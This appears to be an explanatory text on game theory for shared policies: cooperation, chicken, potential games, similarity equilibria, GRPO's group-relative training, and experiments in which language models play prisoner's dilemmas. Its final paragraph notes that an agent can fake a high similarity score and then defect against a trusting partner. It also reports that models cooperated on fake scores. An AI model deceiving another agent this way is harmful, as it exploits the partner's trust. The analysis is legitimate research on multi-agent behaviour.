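U(p) = 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

The slope, 3 − 2p, is positive for every p, so the payoff climbs from 1 when neither player cooperates to 3 when both always cooperate. Full cooperation is the only symmetric local optimum, and gradient ascent on U reaches it from any start. But it isn't a Nash equilibrium. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a partner who cooperates with probability p earns 1 + p more than cooperating, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is the worst shared policy.

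In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or go straight. Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Driver 2: yield | Driver 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1: straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If both drivers yield with probability p, each is as likely to win 1 as to lose 1, so only the crash affects the average payoff, U(p) = −10(1 − p)². The best shared policy is always to yield, for a payoff of 0. A driver who goes straight while the other follows this policy earns 1.

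The symmetric equilibrium is at the p for which both actions earn the same. Yielding earns −(1 − p) and going straight earns p − 10(1 − p), so the two are equal at p = 0.9, where each earns −0.1. (The text of Tewolde and colleagues gives 0.1, but their matrix gives −0.1.) At this equilibrium, the drivers crash once in a hundred meetings.

### The step that breaks

The proof by Emmons and colleagues lets every player switch to the tempting action with a small probability. Suppose two cooperators each switch to D with probability 0.1. Player 1 then faces four cases:

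| Who switches | Probability | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 3 |
| Only player 1 | 0.09 | 5 |
| Only player 2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both | 0.01 | 1 |

The average is 2.89, less than 3. With a common payoff, player 1 would gain the same amount whichever player switched alone. Here it gains 2 from its own switch and loses 3 from its partner's. The two cases are equally likely, so the loss outweighs the gain however small the switching probability is.

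The gradient formula gives the same result for any policy. When all copies raise the probability of an action together, the slope of one player's payoff has one term for its own change and one for each copy's change. For two players who use the first-named action with probability p, the terms are:

| Game | Effect of a player's own change | Effect of its copy's change | Slope of U |
|---|---|---|---|
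| Identical taxis (drive to work) | 1 − 2p | 1 − 2p | 2 − 4p |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate) | −1 − p | 4 − p | 3 − 2p |
| Chicken (yield) | 9 − 10p | 11 − 10p | 20 − 20p |

When both players change a shared policy, each player's payoff changes by the sum of two effects, one from its own change and one from the other player's. A local optimum depends on this sum, but a Nash equilibrium depends only on the first effect. For the taxis the two effects are equal, so the sum is zero exactly where a taxi cannot gain by changing its policy alone. In the other two games the effects differ by a constant, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in chicken. This constant is the gap between the two players' payoffs when they act differently, so in a symmetric game with two players and two actions the effects are equal only if the payoff is common.

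The theorem still applies to a different game, in which the players pool their winnings and split them equally. Each then gets 3 when both cooperate, 2.5 when one does and 1 when neither does. Two players with the same policy have the same expected payoff, so pooling leaves U unchanged. Since the new game has a common payoff, every symmetric local optimum of U is an equilibrium of it. If A is one player's payoff matrix in the original game, the new game's matrix is (A + Aᵀ)/2. A player who defects alone now gets 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, so the dilemma is gone. With more than two players, the same argument works with the group's average payoff.

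### Two ways to train one network

With a common payoff, it doesn't matter whether a program credits each agent's actions with that agent's own payoff or with everyone's. When agents' payoffs differ, the two methods lead to different policies.

If each agent's records contain only its own payoff, the pooled update adds up the effects of each agent's change on its own payoff and leaves out the effects on the other copies. Two learners in the prisoner's dilemma then become less cooperative at every step, although they run the same network and would both gain if it cooperated more. In chicken, they end at a 0.9 probability of yielding. If the records contain the average payoff of both players, the update follows the slope of U, and training ends at full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and at always yielding in chicken. A designer who wants the best shared policy therefore has to include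 the other copies' payoffs in each agent's reward.

### Potential games

Crediting each agent with its own payoff can still amount to climbing a single function. In a potential game, one can assign a number to every outcome so that whenever a single player changes its action, its payoff and this number change by the same amount. The function that gives these numbers is called the potential. Every symmetric game with two players and two actions has one. In chicken, set the potential to 0 when both yield. A driver who switches to going straight gains 1, so the potential is 1 when exactly one driver yields. If the other driver then also goes straight, its payoff falls from −1 to −10, so the potential falls by 9 to −8. For a shared policy the expected potential is

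2p(1 − p) − 8(1 − p)² = −8 + 18p − 10p²,

which is highest at p = 0.9, the symmetric equilibrium.

If both players received the potential as their payoff, they would be playing a common-payoff game, so by the theorem any local optimum of the potential among shared policies is a Nash equilibrium of that game. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because a player gains the same amount from any unilateral deviation in both games. The guarantee therefore holds in every symmetric potential game, as long as the team maximises the potential instead of its payoff.

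The potential and the shared payoff can be very different. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one player defects and 3 for mutual defection, so it is highest where the shared payoff is lowest. Games with three or more actions may have no potential. In rock-paper-scissors, players who take turns switching to the winning action gain with every switch but eventually return to where they started. This would be impossible if the game had a potential, because every gain would raise it.

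### Nearly common payoffs

If every payoff is within ε of a common one, a player at a symmetric local optimum can gain at most 2ε by deviating alone, as with the two taxis and the toll. For the two games here, we can take the average of the players' payoffs as the common one. In chicken, each driver's payoff is at most 1 away from the average, so the bound is 2, and a driver who deviates alone actually gains 1. The bound is still useful because the payoffs range over 11 points. In the prisoner's dilemma the distance is 2.5, so the bound is 5, which is no use because the payoffs range over only 5 points.

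### Teams that compete

The guarantee also holds within each of several competing teams, as it did when Auto and Mobile faced a rival company. But the teams can be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Two companies may each coordinate their own fleet perfectly and still undercut each other's prices until both are worse off.

An opponent can even force a team to share a policy. Suppose an inspector wants the two identical taxis to lose money. He can bet that Auto alone will drive to work, in which case the team pays him 3 if he is right and he pays the team 3 if Mobile alone does. He can also make the opposite bet or not bet. If Auto is more likely than Mobile to drive to work, he bets on Auto. The bet then matters more to Auto than the choice of trip, which is worth at most 1, so Auto would rather always drive home and can't be the likelier of the two to drive to work. The same reasoning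 applies to Mobile, so in any equilibrium both taxis drive to work with the same probability, which must be ½. The two perfect splits, worth 2 each, are no longer equilibria, and the team earns 1.5.

In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is CLS-complete even for a team of two against one opponent. Their proof uses the opponent to enforce symmetry between the teammates. The problem is easy without the opponent, since the teammates could read the best outcome off the payoff table, and also with one player on each side, since there are fast methods for two-player zero-sum games.

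Symmetry between the teams makes the problem even harder. For two teams of three with opposed interests, Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium in which both teams play the same way is PPAD-complete, like finding a symmetric equilibrium in a general two-player game. They also showed that, unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no learning method in which both sides follow the same rule can quickly reach such an equilibrium in every symmetric zero-sum problem. This matters for self-play because the two sides usually run the same program.

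### From Nash equilibrium to the best shared policy

Between a partner who decides independently and an exact copy there are intermediate cases. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, describe them with one number, a similarity b between 0 and 1. A player who considers switching from a policy x to a policy y expects each other player to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to stay with x. The policy x is a similarity equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on these terms. For two players, the switch is worth

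(1 − b) × (payoff of y against x) + b × (payoff of y against y).

When b = 0, the other player never follows a switch, so the definition is the same as that of a symmetric Nash equilibrium. When b = 1, the other player always follows, so x must be the best of all shared policies. A local optimum is not enough in this case, because a player may consider switches of any size.

When b is between 0 and 1, the effect of the copy's change is multiplied by b. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the total effect of cooperating a little more is (−1 − p) + b(4 − p), which is zero at p = (4b − 1)/(1 + b). In chicken, the total effect is (9 − 10p) + b(11 − 10p), which is zero at p = (9 + 11b)/(10(1 + b)), as Kundu and colleagues found for the same matrix.

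| Similarity b | Probability of cooperating | Payoff in the dilemma | Probability of yielding | Payoff in chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.100 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | −0.036 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 1.69 | 0.95 | −0.025 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 2.56 | 0.967 | −0.011 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | −0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the equilibrium in the dilemma changes gradually depends on the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues use 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With their payoffs, defecting gains exactly 1 whatever the partner does, and the equilibrium jumps from full defection to full cooperation at b = ½.

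With more players, the effects of all the copies add up. In a public goods game, three players each have one unit to keep or contribute. The contributions grow by half, and the players split them equally. A player who contributes loses 1 and gets back 0.5, and each copy's contribution brings the player another 0.5. The total effect is −0.5 + 2 × 0.5b, so contributing is worthwhile if b is above ½. With ten players and the same growth, the threshold is about 0.63.

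#### When no policy is stable

For intermediate values of b, a game may have no similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues give a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a player earns 2 for a win, −2 for a loss and 1 for a tie. If both players always pick the same action, each earns 1. A player who considers switching to the winning action expects the other to follow with probability b, so the switch is worth 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is more than 1 for any b below 1. If both randomise evenly, each earns 1/3, but switching to rock is worth (1 − b)/3 + b, which is more than 1/3 for any b above 0. Other mixtures fail in a similar way. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium at b = 0, and a best shared policy always exists at b = 1, but nothing guarantees an equilibrium between them.

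If an equilibrium exists at high similarity, it can't be much worse than the best shared policy. Kundu and colleagues show that with n players the shortfall is at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ times the range of a player's payoffs. At b = 0.95 this is 5% of the range for two players but 37% for ten, because the comparison with the best shared policy holds only if all nine others follow.

#### Why a common payoff removes the disagreement

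In a two-player game with a common payoff, the best shared policy x is an equilibrium at every similarity level. If one player switches to another policy y and the partner stays with x, the payoff can't rise, because x is a Nash equilibrium by the theorem. If the partner also switches to y, the payoff can't rise either, because no shared policy beats x. An average of the two cases is therefore no better than staying with x, whatever the weight b. The two players can settle on x without agreeing on how alike they are.

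Other equilibria don't have this property. In the taxi game where the trip to work is worth 2, "always H" earns 1. A taxi that switches to W expects 2b, so it stays with H only if b is at most ½. In the game with two large groups, the fair coin is the worst shared policy, and any b above 0 makes a taxi leave it.

Kundu and colleagues prove the result for two players only, and it can fail for three. Consider a game in which three players choose 0 or 1 and earn 0 if nobody chooses 1, −1 if one or three do, and 1 if two do. If the last payoff is raised to 1.1, "always 0" is still the best shared policy. But at b = ½, when a player switches to 1, exactly one partner follows half of the time, and the team earns −1 otherwise. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, compared with 0 for "always 0". The team can therefore do better than any shared policy if only some of the copies follow.

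#### Nine language models

To see whether language models respond to similarity in this way, Kundu and colleagues had nine of them play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, telling each how similar, as a percentage, the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They collected ten answers for each setting. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and began to cooperate fully between 60% and 80%, a little above the theoretical threshold of 50%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% (in 70% of cases) and not at all at 100%, and GPT-4o randomised throughout. When higher rewards for cooperation lowered the threshold to 20% or 10%, the models that respond steadily to similarity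 also switched to cooperation at lower similarity. The theory predicted behaviour less well in the three-player public goods game, where the threshold is again 50%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 contributed in at most 42% of cases at any similarity level.

### Samples from one model as players

Similarity gives the copy's effect a weight between 0 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of training language models can give it a negative weight. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model produces K answers to the same prompt, and the program scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If each reward depends only on the answer itself, such as whether a maths solution is correct, subtracting the average reduces noise without changing what the model learns on average.

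But some rewards depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for answers that differ from the others. The K answers are then players who share a policy, and each affects the others' payoffs. Gao and colleagues proved that the expected update is proportional to the effect of an answer on its own reward plus α times its effect on the rest of the group's rewards. By symmetry, an answer affects another's reward just as the other affects its own, so this is the earlier decomposition with a weight of α on the copies. Following the slope of the group's average reward requires α = 1. Scoring each answer by its own reward, without subtracting a group average, gives α = 0 and leads to a Nash equilibrium. GRPO has

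α = −1/(K − 1).

The weight is negative because an answer that lowers the others' rewards also lowers the average the program scores it against. The scores always add up to zero, so the answers compete with one another.

With two players α is −1, so the update subtracts the copy's full effect. In chicken the update for yielding is (9 − 10p) − (11 − 10p) = −2 at every p, so both drivers learn to always go straight and earn −10. In the identical-taxis game the two effects cancel and the taxis learn nothing, because both always receive the same payoff and neither ever scores above the average.

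Opinion surveys give a more realistic case. Suppose 60% of a population would answer yes to a question, and the model should reproduce this split. Gao and colleagues use a reward equal to twice the target share of the chosen answer, minus the fraction of the other samples that give the same answer. With α = 1, the model learns to say yes 60% of the time. The other weights lead to these probabilities:

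| Training method | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Own reward only (α = 0) | 70% |
| GRPO with 8 samples | 73% |
| GRPO with 4 samples | 80% |
| GRPO with 2 samples | 100% |

As the group grows, GRPO approaches the Nash equilibrium at 70%, but it never reaches the target.

Gao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, by having it answer survey questions like a randomly chosen adult from a given country. They measured the squared distance between its answers and the real distribution on questions it had not seen. The untrained model had an error of 0.20. GRPO with two samples raised the error to 0.49, because the model nearly always gave the majority answer, and GRPO with eight samples gave an error of 0.18. Training on each sample's own reward lowered it to 0.13, and a corrected method with α = 1 lowered it to 0.08. The evidence comes from one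 fairly small model, and Gao and colleagues designed the corrected method themselves. But they derived the formulas for where training should end separately from the runs, and the runs matched the formulas closely.

### Copies and deviators

The choice between the best shared policy and the Nash equilibrium depends on whether players can change their policies independently. If one company programs both cars and must give them the same program, neither car can gain 1 by deviating to go straight alone, so "always yield" is the best program. The same holds for a law that applies equally to all drivers, provided that everyone obeys it.

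In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, anyone who can change a single copy of the best shared policy can gain by doing so. Suppose every car in chicken always yields and a few owners reprogram theirs to go straight. If a fraction e of the cars go straight, each of them earns 1 − 11e on average and each yielding car earns −e. Going straight therefore gives a higher payoff until e reaches 10%, the symmetric equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff, so cooperation disappears. A team with a common payoff needs no protection against such changes if they are made one at a time, but a group with differing payoffs needs locked software, a fine of at least 1 in chicken or 2 in the dilemma, or an agreement to pool the winnings.

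Several companies that each control part of the fleet fall between these two cases. Suppose m companies each program an equal share of a large fleet, and cars meet at random. Each car then meets another from its own company with probability 1/m, so if a company changes its program from x to y, each of its cars earns the payoff in the formula for similarity equilibrium, with b = 1/m. The table above therefore also gives the equilibrium between companies. A single company would program full cooperation, two would cooperate 67% of the time, three 25%, and four or more not at all. This interpretation doesn't depend on a view about evidential and causal reasoning, because when two of a company's cars meet, changing the program changes both.

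An agent deciding in the moment has no such control over its copy, and Kundu and colleagues note that their concept then requires some evidential reasoning. A causal reasoner defects however similar its partner is. An evidential reasoner may cooperate, but it needs to know that the similarity is real. The tested language models were weakest at judging this. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated when similarity scores were high, even if the prompt explained that the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores even on expert-level exam questions where their answers mostly differed. In this game, an agent that fakes a high score and then defects earns 3, and the partner who trusted the score gets 0.
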